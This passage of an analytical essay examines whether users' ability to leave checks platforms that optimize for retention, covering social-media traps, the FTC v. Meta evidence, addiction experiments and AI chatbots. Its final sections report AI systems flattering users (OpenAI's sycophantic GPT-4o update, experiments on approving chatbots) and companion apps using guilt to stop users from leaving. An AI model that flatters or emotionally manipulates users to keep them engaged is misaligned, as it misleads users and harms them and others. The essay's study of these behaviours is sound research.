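More severe harm could also make users more likely to leave. Someone who realizes that an app has disrupted her sleep for a year has a much better reason to delete it than someone who sees a few more ads. The ad experiments can't show how many people would delete an app for that reason, and no platform has published a test that deliberately manipulated some users and then counted how many left.

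## Can people who want to leave do so?

People who notice that a service is bad for them may still stay, like Doctorow's baseball parent. Doctorow did not estimate how many users are in that position, but Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) did for American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They compared how much one student would have to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram with how much students would pay to have everyone leave together.

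### Leaving alone and leaving together

The details of the experiment come from an earlier version of the paper, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023). A survey company that specializes in students recruited the participants. Of these, 1,936 started a survey about TikTok in July 2023, and almost 3,000 others started one about Instagram or navigation apps such as Google Maps in August and September. Users could continue only if they agreed to take part in a study that might ask them to deactivate the app. The economists also excluded people who failed attention checks or later disagreed with their own answers. That left 291 TikTok users and 304 non-users, 230 Instagram users and 25 non-users, and 252 users of navigation apps.

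The economists first asked each user how much money she would want to deactivate her account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They told her that they would make a real offer to one student at her university and check that the student's account stayed deactivated.

The rules gave a participant a reason to answer honestly. A computer picked the offer in advance, and she would get it only if it was higher than the amount she had asked for. Suppose she needed $50 to make up for four weeks without TikTok. If she asked for $90 and the offer was $70, she would miss a deal that would have left her $20 better off. If she asked for $30 and the offer was $40, she would have to leave for $10 less than she needed. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) uses a similar method to value a month without Instagram, giving 1 in 100 respondents the chance of a real offer. Such questions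 measure what an account is worth to someone whose friends keep theirs.

The economists then described a much larger shutdown, which they said they would carry out if they could recruit more than two thirds of the students at her university. They asked how much money she would want for deactivating her account if they had also offered to pay all the other participating students to deactivate theirs.

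Finally, they asked her to choose whether all participating students, including her, would deactivate their accounts for four weeks or all would keep them. If she chose deactivation, they offered her money to choose the other option and varied the amount until they found how much she would turn down. If she chose to keep the accounts, they offered her money to accept deactivation. The economists promised to pay each of her classmates the amount that he or she had asked for, so she didn't need to worry that deactivation would leave them worse off. Non-users answered only this last question.

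The published results below come from a brief for the Brookings Institution, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), by the same economists.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment a user wants for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment a user wants if classmates are also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount a user would give up to have everyone leave | $24 | $6 |
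| Users who would give up money to have everyone leave | 60% | 46% |
| Non-users who would give up money to have everyone leave | 83% | 56% |
| Users who would prefer a world without the platform | 33% | 57% |

About 90 percent of users wanted money to leave on their own. They asked for less if their classmates might leave too, as the theory of network effects predicts. But the average user of either app would have paid for everyone, themselves included, to leave it. Only 5 percent of respondents said they would prefer a world without navigation apps, so neither a general dislike of technology nor the way the economists asked the questions explains the result.

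### Why someone can value an account and wish the service away

Suppose one student gave the average answers about TikTok, and a month in which nobody at her college uses it is worth $0 to her. A month in which everyone uses it, including her, is then worth −$24. She would need to be paid $55 to leave by herself, so a month in which everyone uses it except her must be worth −$79, and she stays to avoid that larger loss.

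Now suppose a classmate loves TikTok and doesn't care who else is on it. A month with it is worth $55 to her, and a month without it is worth $0. She would also ask for $55 to deactivate her account. Both students stay, so the platform can't tell from that which one it is making worse off. A recommender rewarded each time a user returns gets the same reward from both.

The $55 is also how much worse the platform could make the month for either student before she would leave on her own. Until the platform has made it that much worse, *r′* equals *r* in the weekly calculation, the threshold is 0, and any manipulation that adds revenue is profitable.

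Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. When they asked users who wanted the platform gone why they still used it, 76 percent of those on Instagram and 40 percent of those on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason. Fewer mentioned entertainment, information or addiction. The trap doesn't depend on weak self-control or mistaken beliefs about the service, so it can hold people whom nobody has deceived. It also differs from Farrell and Klemperer's collective switching costs, because many of these students want their group to give up the app, not move to another.

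A company can therefore increase demand by making it worse to be without its product. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that people without accounts can't see the comments on TikTok videos or full threads on X. They suggest that companies may design notifications to steer users towards whatever they would most mind missing, but they don't show that any company has done so. A long-horizon recommender could learn something similar from its reward alone. If people return more reliably after seeing their friends making plans without them, it will show them more posts like that.

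### How far the student results reach

College students use social media heavily and live among many of the people they follow, so they are probably more exposed to this trap than most adults. The economists expect the size of the effect to differ in other groups. The 25 Instagram non-users are also too few to support firm conclusions about people who stay off it.

The participants may not be typical of students either. In the draft, 43 percent of TikTok users and 54 percent of Instagram users refused to join the study, often because of privacy concerns. Of the Instagram users who refused, 42 percent said they didn't want to be without their account while their friends were still on the platform. The study therefore missed some of the people who would find it hardest to leave on their own. It also probably overrepresents Instagram's critics, since 57 percent of the users who took part said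 they would prefer a world without it, compared with 39 percent of those who refused.

The method has weaknesses. Economists asked students about leaving by themselves but didn't give them the option of paying to leave, so the average for that question is somewhat too high. But in the draft only 7 percent of TikTok users and 14 percent of Instagram users wanted no payment. Even if all of them would have paid $200 to leave, the averages would still have been well above zero. Students also thought the large Instagram shutdown had only about a 45 percent chance of happening. Those who thought it more likely put a lower value on having the platform around, which suggests that the others' doubts hid some of the effect.

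Another problem, which is harder to measure, is that a student might vote for the shutdown because she thinks TikTok is bad for her roommate, and the economists would count this as harm to her. The comparison with navigation apps does little to rule this out, because few people worry that those apps are bad for their roommates. Even so, she would still be using a service she thinks people would be better off without.

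The share of users who want to be rid of a service also depends on what they are asked. On TikTok, 60 percent of users would give up money for a shared month off, but only 33 percent would prefer a world without it. Some people may want a break from a service but not its permanent end. On Instagram, 57 percent would prefer a world without it, but only 46 percent would give up money for the month off. The negative average for Instagram therefore comes from the strong feelings of this minority.

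Some of the economists have also founded a company, Nomo, that works with retailers and other firms to encourage groups to spend time away from social media together. They disclose this in the brief. The company gives them a commercial interest in the finding that people want to leave together.

### What people do when an app is unavailable

A court found that users move easily between the same apps, which may seem surprising if it is so hard to leave. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, had argued that Meta held a monopoly on apps for keeping up with friends. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against the agency in November because it found that TikTok and YouTube compete with Facebook and Instagram.

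The court gave the most weight to an experiment by John List, an economist who testified for Meta. He recruited 6,000 people and tracked how long they spent on each app on their phones. After four weeks he began paying some of them $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram, while a control group got a fixed weekly payment. The people paid to cut back reduced their time on the app by about two thirds.

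People who cut back on Facebook put the most freed time into YouTube, followed by Instagram and TikTok. But people already spend a lot of time on YouTube, so they might have spent any spare hour there. List therefore divided each app's share of the freed time by its share of people's time before the experiment. A ratio of 2 means that an app's share of the freed time was twice its earlier share. For people leaving Facebook, the ratio was 4 for Instagram, 2.7 for TikTok, 2.1 for YouTube and 1.9 for Snapchat. For people leaving Instagram, it was 2.7 for TikTok, 2.5 for YouTube, 2.4 for Facebook and 2.1 for Snapchat. No other app stood out in either group.

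The court also considered four occasions when an app disappeared.

| Event | Where people spent more time |
|---|---|
| YouTube failed for 90 minutes in 2018 | Time on Facebook rose 7% |
| India banned TikTok in 2020 | After nine months, time on Facebook was up over 60% and time on Instagram 150% |
| Meta's apps failed for several hours in 2021 | TikTok gained the most time, followed by YouTube |
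| TikTok went offline in the US for about half a day in January 2025 | Time on Instagram rose 58–72% and time on Facebook 10–12% |

India is the most informative case because its ban lasted. List compared India with a weighted average of other countries whose use had followed the same path before the ban, to account for growth that would have happened anyway. In that comparison group, time on Facebook did not change and time on Instagram rose by about 25 percent. So Indians spent roughly twice as much time on Instagram as he would otherwise have expected.

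### Moving time and leaving a network

These results don't contradict the student experiment, because nobody in these studies had to leave friends behind. An outage or a ban removes an app for everyone at once, so a user who can't open it isn't missing what her friends are posting there. This resembles the shutdown that many students would have paid to get. List did pay individuals, but they kept their accounts and about a third of their usual time on the app, which is enough to check messages and keep up with friends' major news.

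Together, the two experiments suggest that most hours on these apps are cheap to give up, but giving up the account is expensive. List's participants gave up two thirds of their hours on average, for $4 an hour. The students wanted about $50 to give up the account for four weeks. The comparison is rough, because the groups differ and some of List's participants may have moved hours to a laptop that he wasn't tracking. But it makes sense that the first few minutes a day, when a user catches up with people she knows, are worth much more to her than the last hour.

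The ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia concerns only how much time people spend on Facebook and Instagram. The antitrust test is whether customers would cut back enough to make a price rise, or in this case a fall in quality, unprofitable. The court therefore said the relevant question was whether people would use the apps less, not whether they would stop checking them. It observed that people are unlikely to replace one free app with another entirely.

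The FTC objected to evidence of this kind because a monopolist raises its price until customers begin to leave, so they may switch readily at the current price even if they would not at a fair one. Economists call overlooking this the Cellophane fallacy, after a Supreme Court case about food wrapping. The court replied that the alleged overcharge here was mostly extra advertising, which has little effect on use. Facebook users who saw no ads used it only 7 percent more, while those who downloaded TikTok used it 17 to 26 percent less. This is a reasonable answer about ads, but it is less reassuring about ways of exploiting users that they notice less.

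The court and the FTC also disagreed about what it means when people complain but stay. Meta's surveys showed that users' opinions of Facebook and Instagram had worsened over the years. The FTC argued that they kept using the apps because they had nowhere else to go. The court thought the surveys mostly reflected news coverage of the company, since scores moved with events such as Mark Zuckerberg's announcement that he would give away much of his wealth. It gave more weight to what users did than to what they said. Users told Meta they wanted more posts from friends, but when Facebook showed some people 20 percent more of them and others 20 percent fewer, time on the site barely changed in either group.

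The student experiment partly supports each side. It suggests that users have somewhere else to spend their time, as the court found, but also that many stay on a service they wish did not exist. The court would miss the second point because it prefers evidence of what users do to evidence of what they think.

India's ban also suggests that getting rid of one app may not give people what they want. Bursztyn and colleagues asked students about one platform at a time. If a whole college gave up TikTok, many students might spend the time on Instagram instead, and over half of the Instagram users in the study would prefer that it didn't exist either.

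### The young adults who moved to TikTok

Young users moved from Facebook to TikTok in large numbers, and the trial produced unusually good data about the shift. TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018, and as it became popular among young adults, they cut their time on Facebook by a quarter. Meta recorded this mainly as lost time, not closed accounts. In 2021 it estimated that TikTok was reducing active users' time on Facebook by only 4 to 7 percent, but most of those users had not yet installed TikTok. Among those who had, the loss was several times larger.

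Meta changed course by building Reels, a feed of short videos that closely copies TikTok's, and putting it throughout Facebook and Instagram. Reels cost Meta about $4 billion in 2024. TikTok estimated that the shift would also cost Meta 6 percent of its advertising revenue in 2022, because Reels carries fewer ads. By early 2025, Americans were spending only 17 percent of their Facebook time and 7 percent of their Instagram time on posts from friends.

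Meta withheld its new Reels feature from a random group of Instagram users. Users who had Reels spent almost 50 percent more time on the app and were about 5 percent less likely to stop using it. The court thinks Reels probably won back some of the time lost to TikTok, though it doesn't say how many of the young adults returned.

This is the strongest evidence so far that users can make a very large platform change by spending their time elsewhere. Meta gave up short-term revenue to get that time back, as a firm with a long horizon would. The court described the result as a company giving its customers what they want. But, as in Ichihashi and Kim's model, people spending more time on a service doesn't prove that it is better for them. In the 2023 survey, after Instagram had added Reels, many students wished Instagram didn't exist.

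The change also makes it clearer that contact with friends helps keep accounts open. People spend very little of their time on Instagram looking at friends' posts, yet fear of missing out was by far the most common reason its reluctant users gave for staying. The court said that people now share things with friends mostly in private messages, and it described Meta's apps as "primarily recommendation systems hooked onto messaging tools". TikTok can compete with Instagram's videos as soon as someone installs it, but it can't easily replace the group chat in which a volleyball team arranges its practices. A player who wants to leave that chat has to persuade the whole team to move.

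Users who would spend their time elsewhere also see fewer ads. The court found that Meta shows more ads to people it predicts will cut their use least in response, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found a matching pattern on Facebook.

What a recommender learns when users leave depends on how its designers measure departure. Suppose a student moves an hour a night from Instagram to YouTube but still opens Instagram every day to read her messages. A system trained on minutes loses a lot of reward, while one trained on weekly return, as supporters of long horizons often recommend, loses none. Retention was a better signal at Pandora, where listeners had no friends to leave behind and many stopped listening altogether. On a social network, a system trained on return visits can serve the student badly for a long time before it loses any reward. A system trained on minutes is rewarded for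 winning her back, possibly with videos that she finds harder to turn off.

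## Does a returning user show value or dependence?

Supporters of long horizons trust return visits because people usually go back to what they value. OpenAI has said it prefers return visits to time spent as a measure for ChatGPT. But people also go back to things they can't leave alone, so a platform that trains its recommender on retention serves its users well only if most of them are glad they came back.

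### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains that time spent can mislead even a platform that only wants to please people. It compares the platform to a party host who sees an empty bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest who emptied it may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping someone would take them away.

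Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having two selves, one impulsive and one reflective. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user automatically moves on to the next one. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and they treat its preferences as the person's real ones.

Suppose each item is worth *v* on average to the reflective self while she still wants to be there, and the same time spent elsewhere is worth *W*. After each item, she still wants more with probability *q*. With probability *p*, an item tempts the impulsive self into the next one, whatever the reflective self wants. The expected number of items in a visit is

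1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and the expected worth of the visit to the reflective self, compared with doing something else, is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the part of the visit she wants. The second covers the part after she would rather have stopped, when she gets nothing from the items and loses *W* on each. If the visit's value to her is negative, she doesn't open the app.

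The table shows four feeds, all with *v* = 3 and *W* = 1. In the last column, the worth of her alternatives is assumed to vary from day to day, with every value between 0.5 and 2 equally likely.

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Items per visit | Worth of a visit | Days she opens the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 100% |
| Better | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 100% |
| Tempting | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 | 47% |
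| Very tempting | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 | 33% |

The better feed and the tempting feed both hold her for five items, so a platform can't tell them apart by the length of her visits, but it can by how often she opens the app. The length of a visit depends partly on what she can't resist, whereas her reflective self decides whether to come and takes the wasted time into account. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms look at how many people visit, and how often, as well as how long they stay.

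If her alternatives were always worth 1, her visits would lengthen as a platform made its items more tempting, until *p* passed 0.8 and she suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the feed with the longest visits in this setting gives her no net benefit. But in another of their examples, the more tempting items are also better, and she gains from them up to a point.

### Where return visits stop being informative

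Even in this model, the number of visits is a coarse measure of the app's value to her. With *p* at 0.5, she would still open the app every day, though each visit would be worth 3 to her instead of 4. A return shows only that the visit was better than her alternatives that day, so a feed can get noticeably worse before she visits less often.

The reflective self may also have less control over opening the app than the model assumes. Kleinberg and colleagues mention videos that reach people through other platforms, which start a visit before the reflective self can refuse. A notification could do the same.

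Habit is a more serious problem, which Kleinberg and colleagues leave for future work. Suppose that heavy use makes everything else less rewarding, like the craving that Rosenquist and colleagues describe, and halves the value of her alternatives, which now range from 0.25 to 1. She then opens the tempting feed every day. On a day when her alternative used to be worth 1, a visit is now worth 3.5 more than the alternative, up from 1, but only because the alternative has become worse. She stays for five items and comes back daily, exactly as she would with the better feed. The higher retention in the earlier dependence example could equally have come from a better service.

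### How far ahead a user has to look

A user who dislikes what a feed has learned about her can try to correct it by ignoring the items that tempt her. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates when this is worth the effort. The model again has two selves, but here the reflective self decides whether to engage with each item and the impulsive self decides for how long.

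Everyone in the model spends longer on tempting items, but some users get more out of less tempting ones. The recommender maximizes engagement and infers from each user's choices which group she belongs to. A user who prefers the less tempting items can easily steer its recommendations if enough people share her tastes. If the other group outweighs hers, the recommender starts with tempting items, and she has to refuse them to change what it recommends. Each time, she gives up whatever she would have enjoyed.

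In that case she refuses only if her horizon, roughly the number of future items she takes into account, is longer than

r₂ / (r₂ − r₁)

where r₂ is the worth to her of the item she prefers and r₁ is the worth of the tempting one. A student who rates lecture clips at 10 and gossip clips at 8 has to look more than five items ahead. If she rates the gossip at 9, she has to look more than ten ahead, because being right about her own tastes now gains her less per item. If her horizon is too short, she engages with all the gossip and the feed goes on supplying it.

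A button for showing disinterest makes this easier. Suppose pressing it lowers the student's payoff by 1 and gossip clips hold her twice as long as lecture clips. With gossip rated at 8, the required horizon then falls from 5 items to 3.5. A more patient recommender can also help, because it responds to slighter signs of reluctance when there are enough people like her to steer it. This is a point in favor of long horizons.

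Shirali measures the user's horizon in items within a session, not in months, and assumes she knows what each item is worth to her. If her tastes had changed without her noticing, she would train the feed on her new tastes.

### Platforms that trained on return visits

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, trains its recommender directly on how soon people come back. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a reinforcement-learning program that sets the weights on eight predicted reactions, such as a like or a long view, each time a user's app requests videos. The program is trained to minimize the total time between sessions, with a discount factor of 0.95 per session, so a gap twenty sessions from now counts about 36 percent as much as the next one. It is also rewarded for watch time and interactions, partly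 because it takes time to see whether a user returns, as it does at Pinterest.

In a live test against Kuaishou's earlier way of tuning the weights, the gains grew for about 100 days. By then people were opening the app 0.45 percent more often, and there were 0.2 percent more daily users. Next-day retention was up 0.053 percent and retention a week later was up 0.063 percent. These gains are small, but Cai and colleagues say that even a 0.01 percent change in retention is statistically significant on an app of this kind. They write that retention reflects user satisfaction, but they judged the test only by how many people came back and how often.

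In a survey shown after a recommended video, Meta asked users how likely they were to come back to the platform for more posts like it. In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues reported collecting 63,708 answers in 18 countries. Meta asked other users either whether the video had been worth their time or whether it matched their interests.

The team then tested whether each question helped predict who would watch recommended videos the next day. Predictions based on past behavior alone were right 78 percent of the time. Adding the question about coming back raised this to 83 percent, but adding the question about whether the video was worth the person's time left it at 78. One video is a small part of anyone's day, so this doesn't prove that people return regardless of what they think of the service. But a company that chose survey questions by how well they predicted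 returns would drop the one that asked people to judge the video.

Meta trained a model to predict answers to the question about coming back, and used its predictions to adjust the ranking of videos. In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.03 percent, reports of bad content fell by about 1.4 percent, and people pressed "not interested" about 2.6 percent less often. The fall in complaints is the best evidence here that people preferred the new ranking, and the Kuaishou results include no similar finding. The survey is weaker evidence, because someone dependent on an app could truthfully answer that she is very likely to return. Bakhshi and colleagues also caution that two weeks is too short to establish long-run value.

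Facebook ran a longer test on notifications, which can bring people back without any improvement in what they find there. Its data scientists suspected that people who were happier with the service would eventually use it more, so they sent one group only a few notifications for a year, according to *Analytics at Meta* (2023). The group's use gradually recovered, and by the end of the year they were using Facebook more than people who got the usual number. The team says the group's satisfaction also rose.

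Of the three results, this one most encourages defenders of long horizons, because use and reported satisfaction rose together. A short test would have favored sending more notifications. But as in the ad experiments, the company was removing an annoyance that people could easily notice, and a feed that builds a habit may not annoy anyone.

Meta (2022) found that when Instagram chose who received its daily digest by predicting who would click, many of the messages went to active users who would have seen the same stories anyway. Sending these users fewer notifications would improve their experience, but some people are active only because of notifications and might gradually stop using Instagram without them. Both kinds of user return every day, so the company can tell them apart only by seeing what they do without notifications.

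### The users who are no longer there

A recommender learns mainly from the people who are still using it. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, by Ma (2024) of Yelp, models a service where new users join every period and others leave for good. The chance that a user leaves depends on how good the recommendations are for people like her and on personal circumstances that the service can't observe.

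In one case, a service recommends well to one group of users and badly to another, and each group makes up half of the newcomers. The badly served group leaves sooner, so the well-served group makes up three quarters of the users at any time. Similarly, people whose personal circumstances incline them to stay whatever the service does are half of the newcomers but three quarters of current users. Data from current users therefore mostly describes people whom the old recommendations suited or who put up with them.

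Tests on current users can mislead for the same reason. Suppose a new algorithm raises the quality of recommendations from 0.25 to about 0.44 for the badly served group and lowers it from 0.75 to 0.70 for the well-served one. In a one-period test, average quality rises and the share of users who leave falls from 14.1 to 13.6 percent, so the company adopts the change. But in the long run, the service has about 3.5 percent fewer users than before. The badly served group grows quickly at first while the larger, well-served group shrinks slowly, so in Ma's simulation the total number of users stays above its old level until the seventh period.

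Ma cites the Kuaishou test as an example. It ran for 150 days, far longer than most tests, but it's unclear whether that was long enough for the mix of users to settle.

Ma leaves open how the biased data affects training, and the users in the model are never manipulated, but the implication for manipulation is worrying. Suppose half of an app's users return each week with probability 0.99 and the other half, who dislike being hooked, with probability 0.90. Average retention starts at 0.945 and rises to 0.99 once the second half has left, although nobody's feed has improved. A system that counted each departure as a loss when it happened would have had some incentive to prevent it, but one that later trains on the remaining users has no data on what the others wanted.

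### How much use people would not have chosen

The best evidence on how much use people would rather avoid comes from a 2020 experiment reported in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song 2021; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2022). *Digital Addiction* defines addiction as habit of the kind Becker and Murphy described, combined with self-control problems, meaning that people use more than they would have chosen in advance.

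The economists recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads and had them install an app that recorded their phone use. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To measure habit, they paid a random group of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. To measure self-control, they gave another random group a feature for setting daily time limits on each app. A new limit took effect only the next day, and in most cases users couldn't override it on the spot.

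The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. People still used the apps 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. If use had no effect on later use, the difference should have disappeared as soon as the payments ended.

The limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over twelve weeks. They were optional, but 78 percent of the group set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the end. On average, people gave up $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks. Someone happy with her use would have no reason to pay for a feature that limits it.

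Participants only partly understood their own behavior. They predicted quite accurately that the payments would have a lasting effect, but those who knew the payments were coming hardly cut down beforehand, although they would have done so if they had taken the habit into account. Without any treatment, they underestimated their use over the next three weeks by about 4 percent. Most participants therefore knew they had a problem and slightly underestimated it, so they are closer to the sophisticated users in Kleinberg and colleagues' model than to Bob in the conspiracy example.

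Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems accounted for 48 minutes a day, or 31 percent of use. This is more than twice the effect of the limits, because in the model each day of overuse also increases the next day's demand. The estimate depends on assumptions about how demand works and how quickly habits fade. The sample wasn't typical of American adults, and the experiment took place early in the pandemic. The economists also guided people through setting their limits, so offering the feature without that help would probably have had less effect.

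Six years later, in the brief *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) add that participants varied widely around the average. Self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. They also note that short-video feeds have grown enormously since 2020 and that their youngest participants were 18.

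### What this means for training on retention

The experiment measured minutes of use, not how many visits people regretted, but it does show that a good part of later use comes from earlier use. Suppose a feed tempts someone into an extra hour a day for three weeks, and that the effect fades at the same rate as the effect of the payments did. She would then spend about 20 extra minutes a day on it over the next three weeks and 13 over the three after that, even if the feed had stopped tempting her. Only a recommender with a long horizon is rewarded for those minutes, so, as in the dependence example, looking further ahead increases its incentive to tempt her.

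But habit on its own need not harm anyone, as in Becker and Murphy's theory. Allcott and colleagues point out that it can come from learning or investment that benefits the user, as when someone returns to a language course because she can now follow the lessons.

Retention is also a useful signal of value. According to the economists' model, people without self-control problems would still spend about 69 percent as much time on these apps. They estimate that overuse costs Americans about $20 billion a year, whereas studies of individual platforms put their value to American users at between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year. Many returning users probably value a service and also use it more than they want to. But a recommender trained to raise retention further can do so by increasing either the use they value or the use they would rather avoid.

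### Telling the two kinds of return apart

A platform can tell whether users return out of contentment or dependence only by measuring something the two groups would do differently.

| Measurement | A user who is glad to return | A dependent user |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a daily time limit | Ignores it or sets it above her normal use | Sets it below her normal use |
| Put a pause in the feed | Usually carries on | Often leaves at the pause |
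| Ask her to predict next month's use | Is about right | Guesses too low |
| Ask how long she wanted to stay | Names about the time she spent | Names much less |

Limits are probably the best of these measures, because they rely on what people do and because a user who isn't serious gives something up by setting one. In the 2020 experiment, only about a quarter of participants said they were interested in setting time limits, but 89 percent of those who got the feature used it, so asking people beforehand would miss many who would use limits. A platform also needs predictions, which can detect people who have no idea that they overuse an app, while limits can't. Neither would detect someone like Bob, whose preferences have changed until he endorses the result.

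Kleinberg and colleagues suggest tracking how these measures change as a platform optimizes. If more people add pauses to their feeds while engagement is rising, the platform is probably raising engagement at their expense. Satisfaction surveys can also help if the platform compares the answers with the length of each visit. In the model, satisfaction that rises with longer visits and then falls suggests that the items are valuable but hard to stop viewing. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimizing regret, because people who never open the app also have no regret about using it.

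A platform could measure how much of users' return is habit by paying them to cut down for a few weeks and then checking whether they stay away. To find out whether they mind the habit, it would also have to offer them a way to limit their use. Facebook withheld notifications from a random group of users for a year. This kind of test separates people who return on their own from those who need prompting, but a dependent user may also return without prompting.

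The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) proposes that people outside the company survey users about regret and loss of self-control, to check whether the platform serves their long-term preferences. Ma's model suggests that the survey should follow everyone who joined in a given month, including those who have since closed their accounts, because a survey of current users would miss the people most likely to have left over these problems.

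## AI chatbots and companions as a newer test

The argument from exit seems to fit AI chatbots such as ChatGPT better than it fits social networks. Many people pay for a chatbot by the month, so the firm loses money when they cancel, and several rivals offer much the same service. People also don't need to use the same chatbot as their friends, so the fear of missing out that kept students on Instagram gives them little reason to stay.

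OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) makes a version of this argument. The company wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came to do. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. "Our goals are aligned with yours," it added, because people whom ChatGPT helps will stay subscribed for the long term. The same post introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

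A flat monthly fee removes the incentive to use addictive features, as in Ichihashi and Kim's model. OpenAI also pays for the computing behind each answer, so a subscriber who chats all night is less profitable than one who asks two questions. But OpenAI still profits from anything that keeps people subscribed, and people renew out of dependence as well as satisfaction, for example when they can no longer write a difficult email without ChatGPT.

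### The flattering update of April 2025

Three months earlier, OpenAI had relied on its own misleading measures of what users liked. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), ChatGPT began praising virtually any idea, even impractical or harmful ones.

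OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains a model by scoring its answers on several signals and making high-scoring answers more likely, much as X ranks posts by adding up weighted reactions. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes, which had each looked good on their own, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

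OpenAI then tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific pre-launch test for sycophancy. It chose to follow the users' approval over the testers' doubts.

OpenAI watched how people used the new version for two days and had decided by Sunday, April 27, that it was a mistake. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users got it back first. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that several journalists had already contacted him about the problem (Willison 2025).

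OpenAI's detailed account mentions user feedback but no cancellations. Three days would have been too short to see whether people were coming back less often, and any departures were too few to stop ChatGPT from growing. It had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and 700 million by August. In Hirschman's terms, the documented response was voice, and it worked within days because the flattery was blatant enough for people to complain about.

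Defenders of optimizing for the long term can still cite this episode in their favor. In a passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up is a very short-term signal. But training on return visits would have prevented the mistake only if flattered users come back less.

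### Flattery and the wish to come back

Experiments suggest that users may come back more to chatbots that take their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 widely used models do this. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 percent of cases on average.

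The team then asked 800 Americans to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Each participant got one of two versions of GPT-4o, and the preprint includes the instructions for both (Cheng, Lee and colleagues 2025). One version treated the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other treated them as the opposite. The flattering version approved of people's actions about as often as commercial chatbots do.

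People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more, rated its answers 9 percent higher and said they were 13 percent more likely to use it again for similar questions. Participants called the flattering version objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one. They did not know the flattering version had been set to agree with them, which makes this close to covert manipulation.

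Both versions were extreme, so part of the 13 percent gap may come from people disliking a chatbot that told them off. The team left out a neutral version because participants often read neutral answers as approval. People also reported only their intentions after one conversation, and nobody checked whether they returned. Someone who followed the chatbot's advice and lost a friend might trust it less a month later.

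Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about a fight with her sister. She comes away surer that she was right, less likely to call her sister, and more inclined to ask the chatbot next time. Even if she eventually regrets this, she may keep using the chatbot, because someone who has stopped talking to her sister has more need of a chatbot to confide in. Cheng and colleagues raise the possibility that repeated use will displace human relationships. Much of the harm also falls on the sister, who can't punish the company by leaving because she isn't a user. The argument from exit doesn't address harm to people like her.

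These results seem to conflict with the complaints of April 2025, probably because ChatGPT's flattery was more extreme then. People could tell something was wrong when it praised obviously bad ideas, but a chatbot that agrees with them about a family argument seems perceptive. Luguri and Strahilevitz found the same difference between aggressive and mild dark patterns.

### Companions that resist a goodbye

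Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner and earn money through subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what these chatbots do when a user says goodbye, which is when the company can tell it is about to lose the user's attention. Across three sets of chatbot conversations, users said goodbye in between 11 and 23 percent of them, and in more than half of the longest ones.

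The team tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o pose as a human user, chat for four exchanges and then say goodbye. They repeated this 200 times on each app. Two of the researchers read the replies and marked those that used emotional tactics to keep the user from leaving, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. They found such replies to 59 percent of farewells on PolyBuzz, 57 percent on Talkie, 31 percent on Replika, 26.5 percent on Character.ai and 13.5 percent on Chai. They found none on the sixth app, Flourish, whose maker is a public benefit corporation focused on wellness and sold no premium add-ons.

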